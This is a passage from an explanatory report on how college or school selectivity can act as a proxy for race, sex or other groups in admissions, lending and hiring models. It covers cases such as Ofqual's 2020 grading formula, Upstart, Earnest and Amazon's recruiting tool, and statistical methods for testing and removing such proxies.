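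Two days before that decision, Parcoursup's ethics committee had published a report that leaned toward the opposite view. It invited the ministry to consider adjusting marks according to the lycée, as the title of AEF info's *Le Comité éthique et scientifique invite à réfléchir au redressement des notes* (2019) indicates. The two positions are compatible if the adjustment only corrects for differences in marking, but an admissions committee that prefers famous lycées can describe that preference as a correction.

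Some courses continued to score applicants by their lycée. In a written question to the minister, *Manque de transparence de Parcoursup* (Assemblée nationale), the deputy Sylvia Pinel cited the national audit office's finding that 20 percent of the most oversubscribed non-selective courses had done so in 2019. Either the practice had spread quickly since the minister's earlier reply or the ministry hadn't known about it. A later Assemblée nationale report criticised the way courses allowed for differences in marking as "peu objective" (not very objective).

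Students won more disclosure through a case brought by the student union UNEF. France's constitutional court required institutions to publish, after each year's admissions, the criteria they had used and how far they had relied on algorithms (Conseil constitutionnel, *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020*, 2020). In the 2021–22 session, deputies brought the education committee of the Assemblée nationale a bill that would have ended any use of an applicant's lycée in admissions.

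### England's exam grades in 2020

England cancelled its A-level exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. University offers depend on A-level grades, so the exams regulator, Ofqual, had to find another way to award them. Teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Their grades were generous. About 38 percent were A or A*, compared with 25 percent of the grades awarded in 2019. Ofqual therefore set most of them aside and calculated how many of each grade a school should get:

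*share of students at a grade* = *C* + *r* × (*q* − *p*)

*C* is the share of the school's students who earned that grade in that subject over the previous three years. *q* is the share that national data would predict for the class of 2020 from its exam results at 16, *p* is the same prediction for the earlier classes, and *r* is the proportion of the 2020 class with such results on record. Suppose 5 percent of a college's past chemistry students got an A*, the exam results at 16 predict 9 percent for this year's class and 6 percent for the earlier ones, and everyone has results on record. The college then gets A*s for 8 percent of this year's class, or two students in a class of 25, and they go to the two whom the teacher ranked highest.

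One exceptional student could barely change this. If students' earlier results gave her a 40 percent chance of an A* and each of her classmates a 5 percent chance, she would raise *q* for a class of 30 by 1.2 percentage points, or about a third of one A*. At a college that hadn't produced an A* in three years, she might well get an A however good she was.

Ofqual's statisticians had chosen a formula that used the school's past results as a direct input. They made an exception for small classes, where past results are too erratic to use. In classes of five or fewer students, the teachers' grades stood, and in classes of up to about 15 they still had some influence. Private schools teach many more small classes than large state colleges do. When the results came out on August 13, the share of A and A* grades had risen from the previous year by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by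 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges.

Of all grades, 39 percent were lower than the teachers had proposed. The share of students with a C or better was 10.4 percentage points lower than under the teachers' grades among the poorest students, and 8.3 points lower among the richest. Ofqual argued that teachers had been more generous to poorer students, and that its analysis had found no sign that the process introduced bias. That may be correct on average, but it didn't resolve the complaint of a student who had lost a university place because of how other people at her college had done in 2017. On August 17, after protests, the government and Ofqual let students keep their teachers' grade wherever it was higher.

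I would not call this historical bias in the sense used here, because no committee had treated comparable students unequally in the earlier exams. The formula carried forward the effects of unequal prior opportunity, even for individuals who might have overcome them.

### Upstart and the college a borrower attended

Lenders have used college data in a way closer to admissions prediction. Upstart is an American company whose software approves and prices loans for partner banks. Upstart (2020) told the federal consumer finance regulator that every loan made through its platform helps train its model. The model learns from how borrowers repay, so it is an outcome-trained model with selective labels.

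The Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, requested quotes for a $30,000 five-year loan for a hypothetical borrower, changing only the college, and published the results in February 2020 as *Educational Redlining*. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would have paid about $3,500 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University. A graduate of New Mexico State University, which has many Hispanic students, would have paid about $1,700 more. The college clearly changed the price, but a test of three colleges and one hypothetical borrower can't show whether Black borrowers in general paid more, or whether the price differences reflected real differences in repayment.

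A group of Democratic senators then asked Upstart how it used colleges, and learned that it grouped them by the average admissions test scores of their entering students, the encoding described earlier. Upstart later replaced the test scores with graduates' incomes and adjusted the model so that minority-serving institutions, taken together, were rated the same as other institutions.

The NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center had raised concerns with the company about the risk to students of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges. The three agreed on an outside monitor, the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax. The firm began publishing in April 2021 with its *Initial Report of the Independent Monitor* (2021) and finished in March 2024.

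Its results were mixed. Relman Colfax found no quantitative evidence that any single variable in the model worked as a close proxy for a protected group. In a joint statement with the other parties, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021) called this a key finding, since education data had prompted the agreement, but noted that such tests can't rule out proxies formed by several variables interacting. The monitor also found no disparities in pricing, the subject of *Educational Redlining*, but by then Upstart had changed how it treated colleges.

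It did find that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white ones. According to the second report from Relman Colfax, the firm measured this gap without adjusting for legitimate differences in creditworthiness, so the gap alone created a duty to look for a fairer model but didn't establish a violation. Such a gap can arise without any close proxy if incomes or credit histories differ between groups.

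Upstart called the disparity "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities, including credit scores", according to National Mortgage News. The Student Borrower Protection Center (2024) reports that Upstart accepted nearly all the recommendations of its monitor, Relman Colfax, but rejected an alternative model that the monitor believed would have narrowed the gap. They disagreed about how to judge whether the alternative predicted well enough. Relman Colfax wanted to allow for the uncertainty in any model's future performance, so that a slightly less accurate model might still count as comparable. The monitorship ended without resolving the disagreement.

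### Earnest and college default rates

Earnest, a student loan company, also scored borrowers by their college, but its staff chose the weight. The US Department of Education publishes a "cohort default rate" for each college, the share of its borrowers who default on their loans. Until September 13, 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans converted that rate into a subscore. Staff selected the variables and weights in this scorecard because they expected them to predict default, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement filed in July 2025.

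Everyone from the same college got the same subscore. If 20 percent of a college's borrowers defaulted, each of the other 80 percent lost as many points as a borrower who had defaulted. The default rate also doesn't measure selectivity or teaching, because graduates whose parents can cover a missed payment are less likely to default, whatever the college taught them.

The Attorney General's Office alleged that the subscore was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones, though the settlement gives no figures for the gap. It also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Refused applicants would have had trouble working out that their college had counted against them. Earnest's staff picked the official reasons for refusal from a drop-down menu. Some versions left out educational variables such as the default rate and the school's rank, so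 staff who couldn't find the real reason chose another one.

In 2019, Earnest launched a second model, for new student loans. The office alleged that Earnest had designed it, at least in part, to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. Those decisions came from the scorecard and from underwriters who, until 2018, could override it, for instance by giving better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. If Earnest used decisions from before September 2017, the new model could have learned the penalty for certain colleges from them, even without the default rate as an input. The settlement doesn't specify which years' decisions Earnest used.

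Earnest denied all the allegations but settled. It paid $2.5 million and agreed to test its models every year for unfair disparities and to stop using default rates and school rank as inputs. The settlement also forbids any future model to replicate Earnest's rule of automatically refusing non-citizens without a green card. For the two college variables, it forbids only their use as inputs, so a model that imposed the same penalty through other variables would not breach that clause, and the yearly tests would have to detect it.

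### Amazon and two women's colleges

Amazon's experimental recruiting tool is the best-known case of a model that learned to mark people down for their college. From 2014, a team at Amazon trained models on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Reuters reported this in October 2018, based on interviews with people who had worked on the tool.

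The team edited the models to ignore those terms but couldn't be sure the models wouldn't sort people by sex in other ways, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Reuters's sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Neither Amazon nor Reuters published a measured disparity, the names of the colleges or the exact label, so it isn't certain that the models copied past hiring decisions rather than just the typical content of past applicants' résumés.

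Attendance at a women's college reveals an applicant's sex, but when few applicants attended one, someone looking for features that leak a lot on average would overlook it. Suppose 250 of 1,000 applicants are women, and five of them went to a women's college. By the formula given earlier, each of the five bears the full amount of any penalty on women. Yet the column recording attendance at a women's college explains only about 1.5 percent of the variation in sex, and on its own would pass on only that share of the average gap.

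The penalty for naming a women's college also has nothing to do with selectivity. Some women's colleges are among the most selective in the United States, and a model that gave points for selectivity could still take those points away for the name.

### Hiring games and the Workday lawsuit

Two more recent hiring cases, often cited in discussions of biased selection, provide little evidence about schools. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and colleagues analysed about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions, all screened by the vendor Pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as focus and risk tolerance (Stanford University, 2026), and a model for each position either recommended them or didn't. The scores used no school variable.

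The researchers applied the "four-fifths rule", a US guideline that flags a position if one group's recommendation rate is less than 80 percent of the most favoured group's. About 11 percent of positions failed the rule for Black applicants, and those positions received 26 percent of Black applicants' applications, even though Pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before using it. A recommendation only puts an applicant in the pool that a human reviews (Fortune, 2026), so the study doesn't show who got the jobs.

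Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* reports that the disparity disappeared when the researchers combined all the positions. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants apply for each of two jobs, and the models recommend half the white applicants both times. If they recommend 60 Black applicants for one job and 30 for the other, the combined rates are 45 and 50 percent, a ratio of 0.9, which passes the four-fifths rule. The second job alone has a ratio of 0.6, which fails. A university that checked its graduate admissions only as a whole could likewise miss a biased model in one department.

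In *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiff's college appears only in the allegations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's platform and was rejected every time, once at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after applying. His résumé shows that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse College, a historically Black men's college. He argues in his complaint that screening tools can infer race from inputs such as zip code and "college attended".

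In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this as plausible. At that stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so the order doesn't establish that any Workday tool considered where Mobley studied. The court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims proceed. Judge Rita Lin had asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly rejected every graduate of a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer who didn't know about it couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor weren't liable either, nobody would be, which was one of the judge's reasons for holding that a vendor can be sued as an employer's agent.

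Workday denies the allegations and told HR Dive (2026) that its recruiting tools are "not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". That statement describes a group-blind model, so it doesn't address the complaint's point about colleges.

The case was still in progress in July 2026. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley invite other applicants across the country to join him, but only on the age claim. His own claim of disparate impact by race survives. On June 22, 2026, Judge Lin allowed claims under California law and a new allegation that the tools use employment gaps as a proxy for illness (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). In July, she refused Workday an early appeal on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.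 By June 1, the court had also ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's own bias tests, so the plaintiffs won't see them. Those tests are the most likely place to find out whether a college like Morehouse affects a score.

### Learned weights and written rules

| System | Use of the school or college | Source of its weight |
|---|---|---|
| St George's | None at issue | A programmer copying a panel |
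| Parcoursup's local tools | Lycée, as a bonus or a correction for marking | Admissions committees |
| England's 2020 grades | School's past results in the subject | Ofqual's formula |
| Upstart | Colleges grouped by test scores, later by graduates' incomes | Training on repayment |
| Earnest, refinancing | College's default rate | Staff |
| Earnest, new loans | School rank and other educational variables | Allegedly, a model built to replicate earlier decisions |
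| Amazon | Names of two women's colleges | Training on past résumés |
| Pymetrics | None | – |
| Workday | Alleged, not established | Unknown |

People wrote the scoring rules for Parcoursup, England's grades, Earnest's scorecard and the Dutch student-finance agency's fraud check, which scored students partly by their type of education. Such rules can do as much harm as weights a model learns from data, but they are easier to find and abolish because someone wrote them down. St George's is an intermediate case because its program inherited a panel's bias, but a programmer put that bias in by hand.

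Amazon's tool is the clearest case of a model learning past bias through the college applicants attended, but the evidence is one news report, and the tool may never have been used to make decisions. Earnest's model for new loans is a second case if the allegations are correct. Upstart's model also learned its weights, but from repayment, and the monitor found no close proxy among them. Nobody has shown in any of these cases that a deployed model learned a committee's bias against a group through the *selectivity* of the institutions that group's members had attended. GRADE may have learned such a bias, but nobody has published its scores for institutions.

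## How can a feature be tested as a proxy, and does removing it help?

A college can test whether selectivity acts as a proxy in its model if it has recorded the group membership of at least some applicants. Different tests can disagree about the same feature. Some measure how closely a feature tracks group membership, others measure how much it affects the model's output, and a few measure both.

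### Predicting the group from the file

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, proposed a test for an auditor who can't inspect the admissions model itself. The auditor needs only the applicants' features, their groups and the rate at which the college admits the disadvantaged group. The auditor trains a second model to guess each applicant's group from the features and calculates its balanced error rate:

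*balanced error* = (share of A mistaken for B + share of B mistaken for A) / 2

Random guessing gives a balanced error of 50 percent. In the invented population used earlier, 60 percent of the 800 A applicants and 20 percent of the 200 B applicants attended selective colleges. The best guess is that everyone from a selective college belongs to A and everyone else to B. This is wrong for 40 percent of A and 20 percent of B, which average to a balanced error of 30 percent.

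Feldman and colleagues connect this number to the four-fifths rule. Suppose a college admits 10 percent of A and 8 percent of B, which only just satisfies the rule. An observer who guesses that everyone admitted is from A and everyone rejected is from B will be wrong about 8 percent of B and 90 percent of A, a balanced error of 49 percent. Any larger disparity would make the guesses better. In general, a model can breach the rule only if the features predict group with a balanced error below

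50% − (B's admission rate) / 8

If the best possible predictor can't get below that limit, the data are safe for any model. With an admission rate of 20 percent for B, the limit is 47.5 percent, so the invented population fails the test by a wide margin. In experiments on credit, income and promotion data, Feldman and colleagues found that models trained on datasets that passed the test rarely breached the rule, and then only narrowly.

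Failing the test means much less than passing it, because failure shows only that some model could produce a large disparity from these features, not that the college's own model does. Competitive colleges would nearly always fail. For example, if a college admits 4 percent of B, the limit is 49.5 percent, so applicants' files would have to be almost useless for predicting their group. The test also depends on the auditor's skill, since a poor predictor makes the data look safer than they are.

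### Correlation and mutual information

An auditor can measure each feature separately to find out which one is responsible. In the invented population, the correlation between college type and group is 0.32. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Knowing an applicant's college type removes 0.08 of the 0.72 bits of uncertainty about group, or about 11 percent.

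Lenders use measures like these, but without agreed cut-offs. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, cites interviews in which lenders described keeping "green and yellow and red lists for variables". Both measures average over the whole population, so they can miss a feature that reveals group membership for only a few people. To demonstrate this, Sharma created features for 10,000 artificial records, 20 percent of them from one group. Each feature had a region where the group's true share was about 83 percent.

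| Where the group is concentrated | Highest group share measured | Mutual information | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At one end of a smooth rise | 81% | 0.204 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| In one tenth of the records, near the middle of the scale | 78% | 0.098 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| In a value that 1 percent of records have | 74% | 0.009 | 0.51 | 0.16 |

Selectivity could follow the second pattern if many B applicants came from a few colleges of middling selectivity. Selectivity would then have almost no correlation with group, but a decision tree could still single out those colleges. A column that records attendance at a women's college follows the third pattern.

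Mutual information can also rank features misleadingly. In US census data, being born in the United States has more mutual information with being Asian or Pacific Islander (0.035) than being born in China does (0.008). About 98 percent of the people born in China belong to the group, but the score is low because there are only 122 of them. Being born in the United States scores higher even though it makes membership less likely, because mutual information doesn't distinguish between evidence for and against membership.

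### Requiring influence as well as association

A feature that closely tracks group membership does no harm if it doesn't affect the model's output. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) therefore counts a model as using a proxy only if some part of its calculation is associated with the protected attribute and also influences the output.

They illustrate this with a bank that decides on loans partly by zip code. If it lends only in mostly white zip codes, it is using a proxy for race. If it lends in one mostly white and one mostly Black zip code, it isn't, even though zip codes in general reveal race. In a third case, the bank lends in the white zip codes but hides the pattern by also offering loans to people elsewhere who have shown little interest in borrowing. Its offers are no longer associated with race, so an audit of outcomes would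 miss the proxy, but an auditor who reads the model's code would still find the zip-code rule.

A version of mutual information measures association. It runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 only if each variable perfectly predicts the other. To measure influence, the auditor replaces the result of one part of the model with that part's result for another randomly chosen person, and counts how often the decision changes. Suppose a model shortlists everyone from a selective college in the invented population. College type has an influence of 50 percent, because two random applicants have a 50 percent chance of coming from different types of college, but its association with group is only 0.05.

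Whether that counts as a proxy depends on where the auditor sets the two thresholds, and low values can matter. Datta and colleagues analysed the rule for promoting firefighters in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a discrimination case that reached the Supreme Court. The association with race was 0.044 for the whole rule, but 0.051 in its branch for lieutenants and 0.060 in its branch for captains.

Another experiment used income data, with sex removed, to train a decision tree to decide on loans. The tree's first question was about relationship status, whose possible values included "husband" and "wife". The repair method replaced a later question, about education, with a fixed answer and left most of the tree unchanged. The relationship question stayed in the tree but had much less influence, and no part of the tree exceeded both chosen thresholds any longer.

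The test has three main weaknesses. First, it requires access to the model's code, and two models that make identical decisions can get different results if their code differs. Datta and colleagues accepted this dependence on code because they proved that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs could satisfy four reasonable conditions at once. Second, their search misses cases where many weak proxies have a strong combined effect, which is the main danger with a long application form. Third, a person still has to decide whether using a proxy is justified, including whether selectivity deserves its weight in the model.

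Later methods relax some of these requirements. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) adapts the definition to linear regression and exempts inputs that an organisation can justify as a business necessity. *On the Direction of Discrimination* (2018) derives a correction for a finished model by combining it with a second model that predicts group membership. The correction identifies which features act as proxies.

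### Ablation and feature importance

Ablation, which means retraining the model without a feature, is easier than any of these tests. It uses the training files and measures the change in accuracy or in the gap between groups. Removing college type from models trained on data from the three committees described earlier reduces the gap in average scores to zero in every case. The gap had been 1 point for the committee that penalised group B, and 8 points for both the committee that liked prestige and the one that judged preparation. Ablation therefore shows how much of a gap passes through a feature, but not why.

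It can fail even at that when features overlap. Suppose a developer has two measures of selectivity, a Barron's rating and an average entrance score, each recorded as high or low, and they agree for every applicant. The prestige-loving committee admits 40 percent of applicants with high values and 20 percent of the rest. All three models below start at 20 points and reproduce those rates exactly:

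| Model | Points for a high rating | Points for a high entrance score | Decisions changed by shuffling ratings | Decisions changed by shuffling entrance scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Second | 10 | 10 | 25% | 25% |
| Third | 40 | −20 | 50% | 0% |

The last two columns show a common measure of feature importance. The analyst shuffles one feature's values among the applicants and counts how many applicants cross a cut-off, here 35 points. The three models treat every real applicant identically, but the entrance score looks irrelevant in two and as important as the rating in the third. Shuffling also creates applicants who can't exist, such as someone whose college has a high rating and low entrance scores, and the model's output for them isn't based on any similar applicants in the training files.

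Ablation does no better here, because if the developer drops either column, the other contributes all 20 points. Each column therefore looks harmless, even though the two together produce the entire gap. This may be why a random forest trained on physics applications did not need the Barron's rating. The remedy is to remove or shuffle all the selectivity measures together.

A feature's importance also depends on how the analyst measures it. In the files of the committee that penalised B, the blind model gives every applicant either a 29.2 or a 26.7 percent chance of admission. With a cut-off of 50 percent, it predicts rejection for everyone whether or not it uses college type, so the feature has no importance when measured by accuracy. But when the university ranks applicants by the same scores, college type determines who gets in.

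### Sharma's test

Sharma proposes a test that avoids averages. It divides a feature's values into regions, finds the one where a group makes up the largest share of people, and flags the feature if that share is at least

*T* = *kp* / (1 − *p* + *kp*)

Here *p* is the group's share of the whole population, and *k* (*B* in Sharma's paper) is the strength of evidence the auditor requires before flagging a feature.

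The formula comes from Bayes' rule. The odds that someone in a region belongs to the group equal the odds in the whole population multiplied by the strength of the evidence that the region provides. A fixed threshold, such as a share of 95 percent, would treat groups unequally. The evidence would have to multiply the odds by 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but by 614 for a group that makes up 3 percent. The feature would therefore have to provide much stronger evidence of membership before the test protected the smaller group. If the required factor, *k*, is instead fixed at 19, the threshold for the smaller group falls to 37 percent.

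The auditor also has to choose the size of the regions. If each region held one person, the highest share would always be 100 percent. Sharma uses tenths of the records for numeric features and separate values for categories, and recommends a cautious lower estimate of each share to allow for chance. This caution can cause the test to miss proxies. All three artificial features in the table above had a true share at the threshold for *k* = 19, but their measured shares fell below it, with the rare value furthest below. The test did flag all three when Sharma made the proxies about twice as strong.

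On census data, with *k* at 19, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for being male and "wife" as a proxy for being female. It also flagged birth in Jamaica. In the data, 92 percent of people born there were Black, compared with 10 percent of people overall.

Selectivity in the invented population is a much weaker clue. The odds that an applicant belongs to B are 200 to 800 overall, or 0.25, and 160 to 320 among those from less selective colleges, or 0.5. The evidence therefore has a strength of 2. For group A, the odds are 4 overall and 12 among applicants from selective colleges, a strength of 3. With *k* at 10, the thresholds compare with the actual shares as follows:

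| Group tested | Region with the highest share | Actual share | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Less selective colleges | 33.3% | 71.4% |
| A | Selective colleges | 92.3% | 97.6% |

Selectivity passes the test comfortably. Yet ranking applicants by it nearly halves B's share of the places, from 14.3 percent under the biased committee to 7.7 percent. The feature would fail only if 12 or fewer of the 200 B applicants, rather than 40, had attended a selective college.

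This test usually won't flag a broad category as a proxy for the smaller group. Less selective colleges account for 40 percent of A's applicants, so even if every B applicant came from one, the strength of the evidence for B could not exceed 2.5. The test is better at detecting a column that identifies a single women's college or historically Black university, or one that records minority-serving status.

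Sharma intends the test to detect disparate treatment, where a model in effect identifies someone's group and acts on it, not disparate impact, which even a feature weakly linked to group can cause if it affects enough people. The test examines one feature at a time, and Sharma acknowledges that several features can each pass yet together reveal someone's group. A legal article, *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, proposes a standard that would cover such combinations. The standard would be whether a decision tool had the weakest *total* proxy power. One of the article's examples is an admissions committee that considers zip code, high school and parents' income to pursue diversity goals without using race.

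Sharma works at Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods. The test focuses on single features and clears broad ones, which suits a lender whose outside monitor found a gap in approvals but no close proxies. The arithmetic is sound whoever funded it, but the choice of *k* is more open to influence. Sharma suggests basing it on features that people already accept, such as credit scores, even though these differ between groups. An admissions office could similarly choose a *k* that cleared test scores, which would also clear any other feature that revealed an applicant's group no more strongly.

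### Dropping the variable

The most obvious remedy is to delete selectivity and retrain the model. In the invented population this works completely, because no other feature can substitute for selectivity. In real application files, part of the weight will move to test scores, addresses or anything else that varies with selectivity.

To test removal, Ceccon and colleagues repeatedly deleted the feature most correlated with group from the datasets to which they had added label bias, retraining the model each time. In the income dataset, the other features predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93, and changing all of women's positive labels to negative widened the gap between men's and women's true positive rates (the share of people with a positive label whom the model identifies) from 8 points to 55. In the employment dataset, the features predicted race with an AUC of only 0.68, and the added bias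 widened the gap in true positive rates from 5 points to 9. Deleting the strongest proxies reduced the effect of the added bias in both datasets, but more in the income dataset.

An institution could go further and exclude every feature that correlates with group. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) argues that the usual legal view of proxies implies this approach, but that it would fail in practice because nearly every input correlates with race. The few that don't would predict very little.

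The main objection to dropping selectivity is that it may help identify well-prepared applicants. Suppose, as with the third committee, that 75 percent of applicants from selective colleges are well prepared and 25 percent of the others are. A university that fills 280 places by ranking on selectivity gets 210 well-prepared students. If it drops selectivity and has no other information, it has to choose at random and gets 143. Group B's places rise from 22 to 56, but the number of well-prepared B students rises only from 16 to 20, because the university can't tell which B applicants are ready.

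If the committee merely liked famous names, removing selectivity from the model loses no information about applicants' preparation. The model would predict the committee's decisions less accurately whether selectivity reflected preparation or only the committee's taste, so lower accuracy on past decisions isn't a good argument for keeping the feature. Feldman and colleagues point out that a loss of accuracy may even be desirable if the accuracy came from discriminatory decisions. To justify keeping the feature, a university needs evidence that selectivity predicts something other than the committee's opinion.

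### Averaging the group out

Another approach keeps the feature but removes the part of its weight that comes from group membership. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method that eliminates proxy effects while preserving more accuracy than banning the disputed variables. The developer includes group membership in training and then gives everyone the same value for it, as in Žliobaitė's recommended repair.

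Yang and Dobbie illustrate the approach with 100 invented defendants, 50 Black and 50 white, whose risk of missing a court date depends on race and on whether they have a criminal record. Eighty percent of the Black defendants have a record, compared with 30 percent of the white ones. With race in the model, a record adds 54.1 percentage points to the predicted risk and being Black adds 33. Without race, a record adds 70.7 points. The extra 16.6 points are omitted-variable bias, which raises the predicted risk for everyone with a record, Black or white.

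| Model | Average risk, white | Average risk, Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race included | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| Race left out | 32% | 67% | 35 points |
| Race included in training, then averaged out | 37% | 64% | 27 points |
| Trained on white defendants only | 20% | 53% | 33 points |

Most of the gap remains, because the method keeps the weight a record has among people of the same race. If biased policing caused some of those records, the method does not correct for it.

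The same limit applies to selectivity. When the committee has both the prejudice against B and the taste for prestige, averaging the group out reduces the blind model's gap only from 9 points to 8. The method removes the penalty on the group but does not remove a taste for prestige or a real signal. If the university then ranks applicants by their scores, those from selective colleges still come first, and B still gets 7.7 percent of the places.

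The last row of the table shows Yang and Dobbie's second method, which trains a model on the advantaged group alone and applies it to everyone. In admissions, this would help if a committee had been harsh only to B applicants from certain colleges, a pattern that a single group column can't capture. The model wouldn't learn that penalty because group A's files don't contain it. But those files may also include hardly anyone from a historically Black university, leaving almost no data for estimating that university's weight.

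Yang and Dobbie also tested both methods on data from New York City's pretrial system. Each method substantially reduced the number of Black defendants the model would detain, compared with commonly used algorithms.

### Adjusting the feature

Sharma proposes a compromise between keeping a proxy and dropping it, which is to add a correction to each person's value:

*adjusted value* = *original value* + *correction based on the person's other features*

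During training, a second model chooses corrections to minimize the highest group share in any region, with a penalty for large corrections. It needs the group data only for training. In admissions, two applicants from the same college could get different selectivity values because their activities or home regions differed, which would be hard to explain to them.

Sharma tested this on Californian census data, with education as the feature and income above $50,000 as the label. People who gave their race as "some other race" made up about 12 percent of the data but 29 percent of those without a high school diploma. With *k* set at 3, that was just enough to flag education as a proxy. Dropping education reduced the income model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887.

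| Version of the education feature | Highest group share | AUC gained over dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.4% | 0.0102 |
| Adjusted, small corrections | 24.0% | 0.0091 |
| Adjusted, larger corrections | 16.1% | 0.0079 |
| Random noise added | 14.9% | −0.0004 |

The adjusted feature kept most of its predictive value, whereas adding enough random noise to hide the group about as well removed all of that value. In artificial data where the proxy was highly predictive, the adjusted versions of the flagged features kept 68 to 90 percent of the predictive value the originals had added.

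The final model may be able to undo the correction, which depends only on other features that the model also receives. A flexible enough model could learto predict the correction, subtract it and recover the original value. Some of the accuracy that the adjustment preserves may come from this, which would also help explain why adding noise reduces accuracy so much more, since no model can predict random noise.

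The adjustment also can't distinguish a penalty on group B from a preference for prestige or a real signal, because it weakens whatever in one feature most strongly reveals group membership. Sharma's results for the adjustment cover accuracy and the concentration of groups, but not the gap in favourable decisions.

### Comparing applicants within their school

A college can also measure achievement relative to an applicant's own school. Texas does this by admitting the top 10 percent of every high school class in the state to the University of Texas. Feldman and colleagues treat the rule as a case of their repair method, which ranks people within separate groups and treats those with equal ranks alike. They usually group people by a protected attribute. In their invented example, men at the 95th percentile score 500 on a test and women at the same percentile score 750, and the repair gives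 them all 625. The Texas rule instead groups students by high school, which correlates with race.

The loss of accuracy varied greatly in their experiments. A full repair for sex in income data reduced balanced accuracy (100 percent minus the balanced error) from about 74 percent to 72 percent. A full repair for age in German credit data reduced it from 72 percent to 50 percent, no better than chance. A partial repair moves each value only part of the way and loses less accuracy.

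If the university in the invented population could reliably rank applicants by preparation within each type of college, it could fill 280 places by admitting the top 28 percent of each. B would get 20 percent of the places, equal to its share of applicants, and 266 of those admitted would be well prepared. If the university instead ignored college type and drew 280 names by lot from all the well-prepared applicants, everyone admitted would be well prepared, but B would get only about 14 percent of the places. Ranking within each type of college would therefore admit 14 less-prepared students, far fewer than dropping selectivity without replacing it.

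This remedy removes any bonus for a famous school and any penalty that works through differences between schools. It loses the real information in those differences but keeps the information in how students compare with their schoolmates. It doesn't correct for a committee or grading system that treats two groups from the same school differently. It also requires enough students from each school to rank. GRADE had about two files per institution, so a doctoral program would need each applicant's class rank from the college itself.

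| Remedy | Penalty on the group | Taste for prestige | Real signal in selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop selectivity | Can return through other features | Can return through other features | Lost, except where other features carry it |
| Average the group out | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| Adjust the feature | Weakened, unless the model undoes the correction | Same | Mostly kept |
| Rank within schools | Removed only where it works through differences between schools | Removed | Lost |

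If race is the attribute at issue, averaging the group out and adjusting the feature both require a college to use race in training, even though the final model treats applicants without regard to it. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) list a similar possible remedy for proxy discrimination, which is to require firms to use models that isolate the predictive power of non-suspect variables. Yang and Dobbie argue that using race in training this way is consistent with equal protection, but they wrote before the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions in 2023, and Sharma considers it unsettled whether such uses of demographic data are lawful. Ranking within schools needs no group data, but a college that adopted it to change the racial make-up of its students could still come under the Justice Department's 2025 definition of an unlawful proxy, which depends on intent.

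## How is disparity measured when group membership was never recorded?

The tests described so far require the group membership of at least some applicants, but many admissions offices have no record of it. An auditor can estimate membership from other data, calculate the range of disparities consistent with the available data, or get the missing information from the applicants or another institution. The applicant's earlier college complicates all three approaches because it can be correlated with group membership and also affect the admissions decision.

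### Why the records are missing

Several US states, including California and Michigan, forbid their public universities to give preference by race or sex. Universities there may still record race, but a department that may not use the information has little reason to keep it, and Young and Caballero's physics department didn't. After the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions in 2023, the Common Application let colleges hide applicants' answers about race from application readers. The hidden answers may still exist in a separate file that an auditor could use, so hiding them hinders an audit less than never collecting them.

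Lenders have had this problem for longer. US rules require them to record the race and sex of mortgage applicants, but generally forbid them from asking for this information for other kinds of loans. As Sharma notes, lenders therefore usually impute the missing labels, and much of the research on imputation uses financial data.

Under European data protection law, the "special categories" of personal data include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. An organisation needs a specific legal ground to process them. Sex and family income aren't special categories, so a European university can record them more easily than ethnicity.

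### Europe permits testing but doesn't yet require it

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally let developers of high-risk AI systems, including those for university admission, process special categories of data to find and correct bias. The provision, which van Bekkum (2024) examined in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, was intended to resolve a conflict between non-discrimination law and data protection law. It did not cover organisations that use a system someone else developed, as a university often would.

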